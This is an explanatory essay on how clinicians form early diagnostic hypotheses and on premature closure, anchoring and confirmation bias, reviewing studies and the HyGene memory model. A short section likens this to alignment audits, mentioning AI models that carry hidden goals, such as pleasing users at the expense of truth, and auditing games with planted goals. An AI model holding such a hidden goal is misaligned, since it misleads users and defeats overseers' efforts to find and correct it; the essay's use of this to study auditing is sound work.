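# Early hypotheses and premature closure in medical diagnosis, and what they suggest for audits of AI models' goals

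## How clinicians form diagnostic hypotheses

Clinicians can seldom observe a disease directly, so they diagnose it by reasoning back from its effects, such as a cough, a rash or an abnormal laboratory value. Psychologists and physicians have studied this reasoning closely since the early 1970s, and one of their first findings was that clinicians form a few candidate explanations within minutes of meeting a patient. These early hypotheses guide much of what the clinician then asks and examines. Often one of them is right, but if none is, or if the clinician settles on one too soon, the patient may leave with a wrong diagnosis. People who examine AI models for hidden goals also reason from effects to causes, so they may make some of the same mistakes.

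### One patient, from complaint to diagnosis

A 72-year-old man tells his family doctor that for three months he has been getting out of breath on the stairs. *Clinical Methods* (1990), a textbook edited by Walker, Hall and Hurst, describes a similar case in which the physician immediately thinks of the heart or the lungs, and perhaps already of two specific conditions, congestive heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting narrowing of the airways that mostly follows years of smoking). Each of these is a diagnostic hypothesis, a disease or condition that the clinician considers as a possible explanation of the patient's findings. The differential diagnosis is the list of hypotheses under consideration at a given moment. The family doctor's differential diagnosis already has two entries, although she knows only the man's age, his sex and one complaint.

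Suppose the doctor now checks what each hypothesis predicts. If the man's heart is failing, fluid should be backing up in his body, so he should need extra pillows at night, his ankles should swell, his neck veins should stand out and his lungs should crackle through the stethoscope. If his airways are narrow, he has probably smoked for decades, and he should empty his lungs slowly in a breathing test. The man's ankles are a little swollen, but he sleeps flat, his neck veins look normal and his lungs are clear. He gave up smoking at thirty, and the breathing test is normal. Both hypotheses now look less likely. Then the doctor notices that the insides of his lower eyelids are pale, and she adds a third hypothesis, anaemia, which is a shortage of the pigment that carries oxygen in the blood. Anaemia at 72 needs an explanation, and a common one is slow bleeding from the stomach or bowel. Bleeding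 high in the gut turns the stools black, so she asks about his. He tells her that they have been black since he began taking aspirin every day for a painful knee. A blood count confirms severe anaemia, and a camera in the stomach shows a bleeding ulcer.

The doctor repeatedly proposed a hypothesis, worked out what else should be true of the patient if it were correct, and checked. Researchers call this the hypothetico-deductive method. *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making* (Elstein and Schwarz, 2002) describes diagnosis by this method as a guided search for the findings that each hypothesis predicts. The physician Lawrence Weed instead wanted clinicians to gather a complete body of data on every patient before interpreting it, except in emergencies. *The Effect of Hypothesis Generation and Verbalization* (Sprafka, 1973), a doctoral thesis from Michigan State University,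 contrasts Weed's advice with that of Morgan and Engel, who let ideas about possible causes guide at least some of the questions. Sprafka adds that many physicians trained to move from facts to hypotheses reasoned in both directions.

The same man could have gone home with the wrong diagnosis in at least three ways, and it helps to keep them apart.

Premature closure means ceasing to consider reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. The doctor sees the swollen ankles, decides on heart failure, prescribes a drug to drain the fluid and ends the consultation without asking about the patient's stools or ordering a blood count. Some definitions attribute the error to missing information. *The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis*, for example, describes a decision made before the clinician has gathered enough to rule out other causes. Missing information is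 the usual sign, but a doctor can also close early with a full set of results, for instance if she reads the low blood count and treats it as a separate problem to deal with next month. Elstein and Schwarz point out that clinicians can collect data thoroughly and still ignore or misread some of it, or collect little and interpret it accurately.

Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first information or first hypothesis when later evidence arrives. The doctor keeps testing but revises her opinion too little. Bayes's theorem gives the standard for how much she should revise it. In its simplest form, it multiplies the odds of a disease by the strength of the new evidence. Suppose she starts by giving heart failure a probability of 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, and a test result is one fifth as common in patients with heart failure as in patients without it. The odds fall to 1 to 5, or about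 17%. If she comes down only to 40%, she has anchored. Elstein and Schwarz report that shifts from the starting point are typically too small, but also that clinicians give more weight to information late in a case than to information early in it, so the order of the evidence can distort a diagnosis in more than one direction.

A clinician with confirmation bias seeks evidence that supports the hypothesis she already holds, or interprets evidence to fit it. The doctor asks the man about earlier heart trouble, salt in his food and tight shoes, because a "yes" to any of these would fit heart failure, and she attributes his pallor to poor circulation. This differs from premature closure because she may keep investigating for a long time. *Exploring tutor perceptions and current practices in facilitating diagnostic reasoning* includes a table that makes the same distinction, between a one-sided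 search and a decision made too quickly. The distinction is less clear in real consultations. Sprafka retells an observation by two of her teachers, Arthur Elstein and Lee Shulman, about a physician who had decided that a patient's illness was hysterical. He asked his routine questions and got answers that counted against that idea, but did not use them.

### How researchers observed physicians

Groups at Michigan State University and McMaster University in Canada did the founding work. *Research in clinical reasoning* (Norman, 2005), a review by a member of the McMaster group, reports that both groups watched experienced clinicians and students with standardised patients, people who played the same patient in the same way for every participant. The Michigan group encouraged participants to think aloud. The McMaster group filmed them, then played the film back and asked what they had been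 thinking at each point, a technique called "stimulated recall". The groups knew of each other from the start. Barrows and Tamblyn (1980) recall that Howard Barrows, who later led the McMaster studies, worked briefly with Shulman and Elstein of the Michigan group in 1969, when they were about to begin their studies and also wanted to use simulated patients.

Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka (1978) published the Michigan work in full as a book, *Medical Problem Solving*. While the project was under way, Sprafka described its more lifelike part, in which trained patients presented themselves in a realistic office. One was a 22-year-old man with ulcerative colitis, an inflammation of the bowel. Another was a 21-year-old woman with both an inherited disorder of the red blood cells and glandular fever, so a physician who stopped at the first good answer would have missed one of her conditions. Physicians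 formed specific hypotheses early, usually when a finding seemed out of place. They then tested those hypotheses, or continued collecting data by a memorised routine, and used what they learned to rule some out and provisionally accept others.

According to Norman, clinicians form "several" initial hypotheses within a few minutes of the start of the encounter. People often quote a more precise number. In a recorded discussion at the University of Oxford (2013), for example, a speaker says that all of Elstein's physicians had three to five hypotheses in mind within seconds or minutes. The looser wording is safer, because the speaker is retelling Elstein's findings, and Elstein and Schwarz themselves write only of a limited number.

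*The clinical reasoning of randomly selected physicians in general medical practice* (Barrows, Norman and colleagues at McMaster, 1982) reports a study of 18 family physicians and 19 general internists, chosen at random because most earlier research had looked at subspecialists. The researchers sent simulated patients with one of four problems to the physicians' usual practices, for a total of 62 encounters. They observed each encounter directly, and the physician later recalled it while watching the videotape and then analysed the transcript. The physicians consistently developed multiple hypotheses early and used them to guide their questions, rather than working through a routine inquiry and drawing conclusions at the end. This pattern varied little from one patient problem to another. The accuracy of the hypotheses and how promptly they came both played a significant part in the accuracy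 of the final diagnosis.

Because the sample was random, this is the best evidence that early hypotheses are ordinary practice and not a habit of the academic specialists who tend to volunteer for research. It is weaker evidence about what makes a diagnosis accurate. Clinicians think of the right diagnosis sooner in easy cases and also tend to get those cases right, so speed and accuracy could be correlated even if neither causes the other. Four patient problems are too few to separate the effect of an early correct hypothesis from the effect of an easy case.

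In *Clinical problem-solving by medical students*, Neufeld, Norman and colleagues (1981) applied the McMaster method to medical students. They took a random sample of students from three classes, and also observed 22 students once a year from before their hospital placements to the first year after graduation. Each student examined a simulated patient and then talked through the videotape. The researchers coded the transcripts into variables describing the reasoning process, added four measures of how the encounter turned out, and compared the students with a group of doctors. Because the study followed some students over time, its result does not depend only on comparing one class with another.

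In 1978, Jerome Kassirer and Anthony Gorry published a close analysis of transcripts in which clinicians thought aloud while questioning a simulated patient about a present illness. These clinicians also formed hypotheses from very few findings and used them to guide their questions. Kassirer and Gorry wanted to describe how clinicians test and revise hypotheses, and their paper contains little about which clinicians get the diagnosis right.

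All of this research relies on what people report about their own thinking, and psychologists doubted such reports long before anyone used them to study medicine. Sprafka collects the main doubts. In 1917 Édouard Claparède, who had people think aloud to study where hypotheses come from, found that some fall silent at the most interesting moments. People also think faster than they speak. Ulric Neisser objected that a spoken commentary makes thinking look like a sequence of single steps even when several things go on at once, and that talking might force people to think one step at a time when they otherwise wouldn't. Christine McGuire, an expert on the testing of physicians, feared that thinking aloud might likewise make a physician's diagnostic reasoning more orderly than it would have been in silence. Asking physicians to recall their thoughts from a videotape leaves the consultation undisturbed,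 but by then they know how the case went on and may make their reasoning sound neater than it was.

Sprafka tested the first worry by having some participants report their thoughts while working on a diagnostic problem and others review it only at the end. Those who reported as they worked produced more hypotheses on one of three problems, but the requirement otherwise had little effect. This is somewhat reassuring, though she only paused participants to ask for their thoughts, which is less intrusive than having them talk continuously.

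A deeper objection is that what physicians reported may not have been hypotheses at all. *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition*, a history of the dispute, quotes McGuire's 1985 argument that if a diagnostic label "pops" into the clinician's head within moments of the first meeting, the process looks "more akin to the act of pattern-matching". The Michigan group's own evidence also supported this view. Allal, who wrote a thesis there, concluded that associative retrieval, in which one thing calls up another from memory, mattered more than strategic search. Elstein later accepted much of this objection. He and Schwarz think it likely that experienced physicians test hypotheses explicitly only in difficult cases and recognise the rest, much as one recognises a face. Which cases are difficult depends on the clinician's knowledge and experience.

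This limits the hypothesize-and-test account but doesn't refute it. A diagnosis reached by recognition can still serve as a hypothesis if the clinician goes on to check it, as the doctor did with the pale eyelids. But if she acts on it without checking, she may never have considered any alternatives, and an observer will find it hard to tell quick, correct recognition from premature closure until the outcome is known.

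### Whether clinicians add hypotheses later

The evidence that clinicians form hypotheses early is stronger than the evidence that they rarely add new ones after the first few, though summaries of this literature often report both. The evidence for the second claim also depends a good deal on the kind of case.

Gruppen and colleagues, in *The contribution of different components of the clinical encounter* (1988), examined physicians' hypotheses in 119 primary care encounters. In 78% of cases, the physician produced the correct hypothesis from the chief complaint alone, and in a further 16% from the history, the part of the consultation in which the patient answers questions. The physical examination and urgent laboratory tests led to the correct hypothesis in at most the remaining 6% of cases, and did more to eliminate wrong hypotheses. *Clinical Methods* also describes laboratory results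 as mostly confirming or rejecting existing hypotheses.

These percentages can be read as support for the claim, since the physician usually has the right answer in mind before the first question and seldom needs to add another. They can also be read as evidence against it, because in the 22% of encounters where the complaint alone did not yield the correct hypothesis, the history did so nearly three quarters of the time (16 out of 22). When their first ideas were wrong, these physicians usually thought of something new while they were still talking to the patient. The figures also cover only correct hypotheses, so they would not include any wrong ones a physician added late in the visit.

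Early guesses did less well in a study of chest pain in primary care. *Predictive ability of an early diagnostic guess* compared the guess physicians made after the first minutes of the encounter with the diagnosis that stood twelve months later. The two agreed in 51% of patients, and in 65.4% of those with severe illness. The rest of the medical investigation raised the share of appropriate diagnoses above 80%, so a good deal of useful revision happened after the opening minutes. A single guess is a harder test than a list, because the right diagnosis may already have been second on the list. The increase therefore does not show how many physicians added a new hypothesis and how many only changed which one they favoured.

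Late additions matter most when the opening of a case misleads. Sprafka reports an analysis by Elstein's group in which 15 physicians worked through four written problems. In one problem, those who thought of the correct hypothesis early needed less information to solve it. Another problem initially suggested an attractive but wrong diagnosis. Every physician who solved it added the correct hypothesis late. Those who failed never thought of it, and they had restricted the range of information they gathered. The instructions asked for hypotheses at set points, so the study cannot show how readily physicians volunteer new ones, and 15 people is a small group. Still, the misleading problem gives about as direct a view of premature closure as the early research offers.

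*Clinical Methods* calls early hypotheses the rule but notes that in an unfamiliar case a clinician may need much more of the data before an effective one appears. It also describes revision as continuing throughout the encounter, and gives an example of a hypothesis that arose by accident. A physician orders a urine test to look for kidney disease in a woman with swollen legs. The test shows no sign of kidney disease but detects glucose, which suggests diabetes. Less experienced people may respond differently to such surprises. *Hypothesis Generation and the Coordination of Theory and Evidence* reports how novices handled problems that suggested one hypothesis at the start and then contradicted it. The earliest novices changed their hypothesis, ignored the contradictory evidence or reinterpreted it to fit. Somewhat more advanced novices kept the first hypothesis and added others to account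 for different parts of the data.

The claim that clinicians rarely add new hypotheses holds fairly well for common complaints in primary care, mainly because the first set of hypotheses so often contains the answer. But it is too strong as a general statement about diagnosis. Elstein and Schwarz write that many problems are so complex that the initial set does not contain the correct solution, and that a clinician who quickly commits to one hypothesis finds it harder to recast the problem. *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* cites evidence that family physicians may miss cancers that they do not consider early on.

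### The same process with different contents

Early researchers hoped to learn how experts reason so that medical schools could teach it, but they found that students already reasoned in much the same way. In the study by Neufeld and colleagues, most of the variables that described the reasoning process were unrelated to a student's level of education, although more advanced students reached better diagnoses and treatment plans. Only one process variable, a score for the content of the student's hypotheses, was related to both education and outcome. According to Norman, experts differed from novices in producing "not more, not quicker, but better hypotheses", and the accuracy of the early ones strongly predicted the final conclusion.

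Students and experts are probably alike in this because they share a limit on memory. A person can hold only a handful of separate items in mind at once (the psychologist George Miller put the number at about seven), and a consultation yields far more facts than that within a few minutes. A hypothesis lets the clinician combine several facts into one item. Swollen ankles, a normal night's sleep and clear lungs are three things to remember, but together they make one judgement, that heart failure looks doubtful. Sprafka drew on this work on memory to explain why people might form hypotheses early even when told to wait.

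The diagnoses a person thinks of under that pressure depend on what they know. A student who sees the breathless man may propose heart failure and asthma in the first minute and test them as carefully as anyone could, but never think of anaemia because she has not yet connected breathlessness with the blood. Her method is sound, and applying it further would not help much. Because of the founding studies, later researchers turned to how clinicians store knowledge of diseases, for instance as illness scripts.

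A second finding pointed to the same conclusion. Norman reports that the correlation between a clinician's success on one problem and success on another was typically only 0.1 to 0.3, which means, after squaring, that two problems shared between 1% and 9% of their variation. Elstein named this content specificity. Part of the weakness may come from measurement, since a single case is a crude test, but a strong general skill in diagnosis should still have produced higher correlations. Content specificity also explains why Elstein changed his mind about the hypothesize-and-test account. Elstein and Schwarz observe that successful and unsuccessful diagnosticians both test hypotheses, so testing cannot explain the difference between them.

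The evidence for this likeness is limited because the researchers used coarse measures, such as the number and timing of a person's hypotheses, which would miss many differences in reasoning. Finer comparisons do find differences, such as the novices who bent awkward evidence to fit their first idea when their slightly more advanced colleagues did not. Reviewers also disagree about speed. Norman found experts no quicker, but Elstein and Schwarz write that experienced physicians form hypotheses rapidly and that some novices struggle to get beyond collecting data.

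Comparisons between specialties also conflict. *Comparison of diagnostic methods* (1980) describes a McMaster study of 20 family physicians and 20 internists on four simulated patients. The two groups did not differ in the number or type of their hypotheses, though the family physicians asked fewer questions. *The diagnostic process in primary care* (1987) reports that internists generated more hypotheses than family physicians, and more specific ones, and came closer to the final diagnosis sooner. The differences in specificity and closeness to the final diagnosis fit the wider pattern because they concern the content of the hypotheses, but the difference in number does not fit it.

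Sprafka's 1973 thesis bears most directly on whether the timing and number of hypotheses matter. She recruited 30 medical students about to enter their fourth year, half from Michigan State and half from the University of Michigan, and gave each three written cases. Students requested information one item at a time and received each item on a card, so that Sprafka could record the order. She told one group to form hypotheses as early as possible, told a second to withhold judgement until they had most or all of the information, and gave a third no instruction about when to form hypotheses. She then scored each student on thoroughness (the share of relevant and neutral items requested), efficiency (the share of requests that were useful) and diagnostic accuracy (from 0 to 4).

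The instructions made no difference to any of these. Sprafka then regrouped the students by whether their first hypothesis had actually come early or late and whether they had actually formed many hypotheses or few. The combination of timing and number affected thoroughness on one of the cases, but neither made much difference to accuracy.

The finding is weaker than it sounds. The study split 30 students into six groups (each instruction came with and without the requirement to report thoughts), so it could have detected only a large effect. The second analysis grouped students by their own behaviour, which gives weaker evidence than comparing groups the experimenter assigned. The difference between "early" and "late" was also slight, since a student who asked even one question before forming a hypothesis counted as "late". The cutoff between "many" and "few" hypotheses was ten, so a student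 with "few" could still have had more than most physicians seem to keep in mind. Sprafka could not verify that any student followed Weed's recommendation to keep an open mind until all the data were in. She had expected some students to form hypotheses early whatever she told them.

Sprafka's result can be reconciled with the finding by Barrows and colleagues that early hypotheses went with accurate diagnoses. Sprafka timed the first hypothesis of any kind, but what helps may be thinking of the correct one early. Her closer look at individual students supports that reading. On one case, low scorers either never thought of the correct hypothesis or thought of it and dropped it, and they produced a wider variety of wrong ones than the students who did well. On another case, whose solution had several parts, low scorers thought of the parts but did not keep them. A longer list of hypotheses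 did not help these students, and counting hypotheses does not show whether a student dropped the correct one.

### From patients to AI models

An alignment audit is a search for hidden or unintended goals and behaviours in an AI model, and the reasoning resembles diagnosis. Auditors cannot observe the goals of the target model (the model under audit) directly, so they must infer them from its behaviour and sometimes from partial measurements of its internal workings. If they suspect that training has left a model with a tendency to please its users at the expense of the truth, they can predict that it will praise a poor essay more warmly when the user claims to have written it, and then check. A different hidden goal might produce the same warm praise, just as heart failure and anaemia can both leave a patient breathless on the stairs, so auditors must also decide which alternatives to keep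 considering and when to stop looking. Physicians, however, can draw on a long catalogue of known diseases and often learn in the end what the patient had. Auditors have a much shorter catalogue and seldom learn the true answer except in auditing games, where another team has planted the goal and can tell them whether they found it.

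## The case that early hypotheses are an efficient way to search

No consultation is long enough to collect every fact, so a clinician has to choose which ones to look for. The argument for early hypotheses is that a few guesses guide this choice and make a short consultation productive. On this view, the method is worth using even though it occasionally misses a disease, because it works well for most patients.

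### Choosing which question to ask

In the example of the 72-year-old man who gets out of breath on the stairs, his doctor asks whether he needs extra pillows at night. This helps because patients with heart failure are more likely to say yes than patients with narrowed airways. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of patients with heart failure need the pillows, 20% of those with narrowed airways do, and she starts out thinking the two diseases equally likely. By Bayes's theorem, a "yes" moves the odds of heart failure from 1:1 to 4:1, or a probability of 80%. Three answers that each favored heart failure this strongly would move the odds from 1:1 to 64:1, or above 98%, as long as the answers are independent among patients with the same disease. A question that both groups answer alike would not change the odds, so she needs two diseases to compare before she can tell which questions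 are useful.

The order in which she considers diseases matters too. Four diseases might explain a complaint, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. A doctor who checks them one at a time, from most to least probable, reaches the right one after 1.75 checks on average. In the opposite order she needs 3.25. So a doctor whose first ideas tend to be the common diseases saves work, even if she can't explain why they came to mind first.

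Another reason to keep the list short is that working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, has a small capacity. A doctor who tried to consider twenty diseases at once would soon lose track of why she was asking her next question.

### How hypotheses come from memory

This defence depends on the first few hypotheses being good, so it needs an account of where they come from. Thomas, Dougherty and colleagues (2008) offered one in *Diagnostic hypothesis generation and human judgment*, using a computer model called HyGene, short for "hypothesis generation". They meant it to apply whenever people explain what they observe, including when an auditor looks for the source of an accounting error. Lange, Thomas and Davelaar, in *Data Acquisition Dynamics and Hypothesis Generation*, describe generating hypotheses as a kind of cued recall, in which the patient's symptoms remind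 the physician of possible diagnoses.

*Implications of Cognitive Load for Hypothesis Generation and Probability Judgment* (Sprenger, Dougherty and colleagues, 2011) sets out the model's steps. The findings first activate memories of past patients. The model stores each past case as a string of features, with values of +1, 0 or −1, and measures how similar each string is to the findings. It then cubes the similarity to get the strength of that memory's response. Cubing strongly favours close matches. A case with a similarity of 0.8 has a response strength of 0.51, while one with a similarity of 0.4 has a strength of only 0.06. The model drops responses below a threshold, which was 0.166 in the paper's simulations, so a past case needed a similarity of about 0.55 to count.

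Next, the model blends the surviving cases into a composite, giving closer matches more weight. It compares the composite with a separate store of general knowledge, which has one entry for each disease the clinician knows. It then draws diseases from that store one at a time, at random but with better odds for those that closely resemble the composite. Each drawn disease enters a small working set if it is stronger than the set's weakest member. The simulations limited this set to two or four diseases. Finally, the model gives each disease in the set a probability by comparing its strength with the set's combined strength. The set determines what the clinician looks for next.

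The stopping rule applies to the drawing stage. The model returns each disease to the store after drawing it, so it keeps drawing the same ones. Every draw that produces nothing new counts as a failure, and retrieval ends when the total number of failures exceeds a limit, which was ten in the simulations. A lower limit can represent time pressure or less effort.

A lower limit on failures makes the doctor more likely to overlook a diagnosis that rarely comes to mind. Suppose that each time she searches her memory, she has a 60% chance of coming up with heart failure, a 30% chance of narrowed airways and a 10% chance of anaemia. With a limit of ten failures, the chance that she never thinks of anaemia is about one in four. If she is in a hurry and the limit falls to three, that chance rises to about 54%. Even if she does think of anaemia, it may be too weak to enter the set.

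In this model, a person stops generating hypotheses before judging how probable they are or testing them. She stops because her memory produces no new ones, whether or not the diseases she has already thought of explain the patient well. Lange and colleagues add that the original version takes in all the findings at once and generates hypotheses in a single round. It has no step at which a disappointing test result starts a new search of memory.

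For a busy clinician this is still a sensible way to stop. Once most attempts bring up diseases she already has in mind, further attempts are probably not worth her time. Retrieval from past cases also takes account of base rates (how common each disease is) without any calculation. A common disease leaves many cases in memory, and these pull the composite towards it. Sprenger and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people tended to generate probable alternatives and leave out improbable ones. In *Determinants of Diagnostic Hypothesis Generation*, Elke Weber and colleagues (1993) reported that case information, base rates and experience all affected hypothesis generation in medical diagnosis. One would expect all three effects if diagnoses come from remembered patients, although other theories of memory would probably predict them too.

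The direct tests of HyGene took place outside medicine, and their results are mixed. In the first experiment by Sprenger and colleagues, 167 people recruited around a university campus watched 50 days of orders at an imaginary diner, where each of four regular customers chose from a menu of eight dishes. Participants then estimated the chance that a customer would order each dish, while remembering between one and eight letters. The eight estimates for a customer should add up to 100%, but they added up to about 262% when people had one letter to remember and about 272% when they had eight. According to HyGene, the excess arises because people compare each dish only with the few rivals that come to mind. The extra letters increased the excess, as the model predicts, but only slightly.

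In a third experiment, people who had learned the orders with divided attention later gave higher estimates than people who had learned them with full attention. HyGene had predicted the opposite, because in the model good learning strengthens the memory of the dish being judged more than the memories of its rivals. The number of alternatives people could retrieve accounted for the whole effect, which supports the general idea that people who remember fewer alternatives are more confident in the one they are judging. But the result also means that at least one of the model's equations is wrong, and Sprenger and colleagues acknowledge that correcting it has proved difficult.

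The original model also treats every finding as equally important in prompting memory, and Lange and colleagues had reason to doubt this. They taught 72 people to recognise three fictional diseases from four symptoms, only one of which helped tell the diseases apart. Participants then saw a new patient's symptoms one by one. The later the informative symptom appeared, the more often they named the disease it pointed to. A second experiment, with 124 people, tested whether showing the symptoms very quickly would instead favour the early ones, and found no reliable difference. In both experiments participants named a disease only after the last symptom, so neither shows what happens when a doctor forms her first ideas from the complaint alone.

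### Evidence from consultations

If memory works roughly this way, a single complaint should often be enough to bring the right disease to mind. It was enough in 78% of the 119 primary care encounters. *The contribution of different components of the clinical encounter* concludes that a considerable part of clinical reasoning happens at the very start of a problem. The result would be less impressive if physicians named many diseases for each complaint, since a long list usually contains the answer. The paper's abstract reasonably puts "correct" in quotation marks, because a diagnosis that everyone accepts at the end of a visit can still be wrong.

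*Beyond Clinical Experience* (Nendaz, Gut and colleagues, 2006) provides better evidence that forming the correct hypothesis early is associated with diagnostic success. Six experienced internists, six residents (doctors in specialist training) and six senior medical students each worked through the same seven cases with a standardised patient, then listened to the recording and explained why they had asked each question. The internists made the correct diagnosis in 81% of cases, the residents in 45% and the students in 36%. The internists took about 15 minutes per case, the residents 19 and the students 21. The internists first considered their final diagnosis after collecting about 10 findings, compared with more than 20 for the other two groups.

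After the researchers corrected for experience, the odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 24 times as high if the clinician had raised the right disease within the first ten questions. This estimate is very rough because it rests on only 125 recorded encounters, and its 95% confidence interval runs from below 3 to above 220. The final diagnosis also came to mind sooner in some cases than in others, so easy cases may explain part of the association, as they may in the work of Barrows and colleagues. The internists' questions also scored as more relevant, but the researchers defined a relevant question by what the internists who solved the case had asked, so the scoring favoured internists.

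Participants at every level evaluated about 14 to 16 hypotheses per case, and each additional hypothesis raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by about 8%, which does not fit well with the idea that a few hypotheses are enough. Nobody can keep 15 diseases in working memory, so these clinicians must have considered a few at a time and then dropped them. The number of hypotheses a clinician can hold at once is therefore a poor guide to how many she will consider during a case. If the small benefit of extra hypotheses is real, the efficient approach is to hold few at once but keep replacing them.

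An earlier experiment tested how well people interpret findings separately from how well they obtain them. Nendaz, Raetzo and colleagues (2000), in *Teaching Diagnostic Skills*, gave each of 155 students, residents and general internists one of two cases taken from real patients. One patient was a 26-year-old man coughing up blood because testicular cancer had spread to his lungs. The other was a 22-year-old woman whose cough came from chronic sinusitis. Some participants read a vignette, a short written case that contained all the findings they needed. The rest received only the chief complaint and had to request everything else in writing, one item at a time, stating which hypothesis each request was meant to test.

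| Group | Correct with full vignette | Correct from chief complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 36% | 10% |
| Residents | 81% | 47% |
| General internists | 100% | 59% |
| All participants | 72% | 44% |

These results do not necessarily count against starting from the complaint. The participants who did so collected about 19 findings on the man and 22 on the woman, more than the 12 and 11 in the vignettes. But they obtained little more than half of the findings in the vignettes, and those who missed the diagnosis had obtained fewer of the critical ones. The internists, at least, did not simply lack knowledge of the two diseases, since every internist who read a vignette recognised the disease in it.

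Many of them seem to have lacked a reason to ask the right question. The man's vignette mentioned a moderate asymmetry in his testicles, but a doctor who is thinking only about lung diseases has little reason to examine them. Nendaz and colleagues suggest that participants may have missed important findings because they did not have the correct hypothesis in mind while collecting data. If so, the experiment supports the claim that hypotheses direct the search, and it also shows how poorly the search can go without the right one.

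Differences in scoring probably exaggerate the gap between the two formats, though. Participants who read a vignette only had to put the right disease first in a list of three, while the others had to commit to a final diagnosis, and giving none counted as a mistake. Some practising internists "admitted" the man to hospital as soon as they discovered widespread disease in his lungs, or referred the woman to a specialist. Either decision might be right for a real patient, but it left the case without a diagnosis. And with only two cases, the percentages may not hold for other diseases.

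### A disease that never comes to mind

The price of a short list is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that three diseases, A, B and C, could explain a patient's findings, with true probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The doctor thinks of A and B but never of C. If she divides her confidence among the diseases she has in mind, as HyGene does, she will judge the probability of A to be

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2) = 0.67

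and that of B to be 0.33. She is right that A is twice as likely as B. But A deserves a confidence of only 0.4, and there is a 40% chance that the patient has neither disease on her list.

She then orders a test that separates A from B, as a good diagnostician should. It is positive in 80% of patients with A and 20% of patients with B. The result is positive, so she raises her confidence in A to 0.89. But if the test is also positive in 80% of patients with C, the true probabilities are 0.47 for A, 0.06 for B and 0.47 for C. She is now almost twice as confident in A as she should be, even though she chose a good test and read it correctly.

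More tests of this kind will not help her, because as long as her probabilities for A and B have to add up to 1, each result can only move confidence from one to the other. She could learn that something is wrong from a finding that is unusual in both diseases, such as one that occurs in 2% of patients with A and 1% of patients with B. Comparing the two would again favour A, this time at 0.8, but it matters more that the finding is unlikely in either disease. A clinician who asks only which of her hypotheses fits better will overlook this. The man's doctor noticed something similar when his neck veins, lungs and breathing test gave her little reason to believe either of her first two ideas.

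A defender of early hypotheses can fairly object that the example is extreme, because memory tends to bring up probable diseases and should rarely miss one with a probability of 0.4. If A, B and C instead had probabilities of 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05, leaving out C would raise the doctor's confidence in A only from 0.60 to 0.63, which is too small a difference to matter for most decisions. But missing some diseases does so much harm that a 5% chance is reason enough to ask another question. In HyGene, a disease's chance of coming to mind depends on how well it matches remembered cases, not on the harm of missing it. Real doctors may well give extra thought to dangerous diseases, which the model doesn't represent.

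### Rare and misleading cases

Critics of the efficiency argument object that success with ordinary patients is weak evidence about the patients for whom the first ideas are wrong, and simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose that 95 of every 100 patients have a common disease and 5 have a rare one, and that physicians immediately think of the right disease in 76 of the 95 common cases. Their overall score is 76% if they never think of the rare diseases and 81% if they always do. A study of 119 encounters could hardly distinguish the two, because chance typically shifts a percentage from a sample of that size by about four points. The figure of 78% is therefore compatible with both excellent performance on rare diseases and complete failure.

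HyGene itself implies that a misleading case can end the search too early. When a patient with a rare disease looks like many earlier patients with a common one, the doctor keeps recalling the common disease, and each repetition counts toward the number of failures at which the search stops. The rare disease therefore has few chances to come to mind. A common complaint would make this worse by filling memory with similar cases, and a busy clinic would make it worse by lowering the limit on failures.

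The experiment with two cases does not show the pattern one might expect from this. Among participants who started from the chief complaint, 49% diagnosed the man's metastatic cancer and 40% the woman's sinusitis, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People can miss an everyday disease too if the complaint does not lead them to it. Perhaps coughing up blood at 26 is alarming enough to keep people looking, whereas a cough after flu is not.

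Critics of early hypotheses also need to propose an alternative, and there is little evidence that gathering more data first works better. Sprafka's students did no better when she told them to withhold judgement, although her study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. In the 2006 study by Nendaz and colleagues, the residents and students collected at least as many findings per case as the internists but were correct about half as often. They also knew less medicine, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of thoroughness, but it does show that collecting a lot of data doesn't make up for not knowing what to look for. Considering a longer list of diseases for every patient also takes time. In the example above, a doctor would spend extra time on 95 patients to help at most 5, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the rare diseases are and how easily she can check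 for them.

Efficiency is therefore a strong reason to start with a few hypotheses, but a much weaker reason to keep them once the findings fit badly. By then the clinician has new information to prompt her memory, and searching it again takes very little time. Pale eyelids brought anaemia to the doctor's mind when breathlessness alone had not. Limits on memory can explain why she did not think of anaemia at the start, but they do not so easily explain why a doctor who saw the pale eyelids and knew what they could mean would keep treating the man for heart failure.

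## Premature closure as a cognitive bias

Suppose the doctor of the breathless 72-year-old man sees his pale eyelids, knows that pallor can mean anaemia, and keeps treating him for heart failure. Many physicians who study diagnostic error would attribute her mistake to a cognitive bias, a tendency to depart from sound reasoning in a predictable direction. The emergency physician Pat Croskerry is a leading advocate of this explanation, and the internist Mark Graber supplied some of its most cited evidence. They would say that she knew enough medicine but reached a diagnosis by fast intuition and failed to check it with slower analysis. Since everyone thinks in both ways, they expect even knowledgeable clinicians to make this mistake.

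### Fast judgement and slow checking

Psychologists call the underlying theory dual process theory. Type 1 processes are fast and automatic, and people are mostly unaware of them. An experienced doctor uses them when she recognises a shingles rash at a glance. Type 2 processes are slow, deliberate and limited by working memory, and she needs them to work out how far a test result should change the odds of a disease. Many writers call them System 1 and System 2, names that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made popular.

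In *The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis*, Croskerry, Campbell and Petrie trace the modern theory to work by Schneider and Shiffrin in 1977. They find the basic idea much earlier, in Thomas Paine, who in 1794 distinguished thoughts we produce by reflection from those that "bolt into the mind of their own accord". He wrote that he examined whether thoughts of the second kind were worth entertaining. Advocates of the bias explanation think clinicians too often fail to examine such thoughts.

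On this account, an error requires two failures. The man's breathlessness and swollen ankles resemble those of many patients the doctor has treated for heart failure, so Type 1 processes bring that disease to mind at once. Type 2 processes could still catch the mistake, but checking takes effort and nothing prompts her to do it. Croskerry and colleagues describe a sequence in which a simple association leads to anchoring, which leads to premature closure if the clinician makes no adjustment. They stress that she does not choose to skip a check, because Type 1 processes run automatically.

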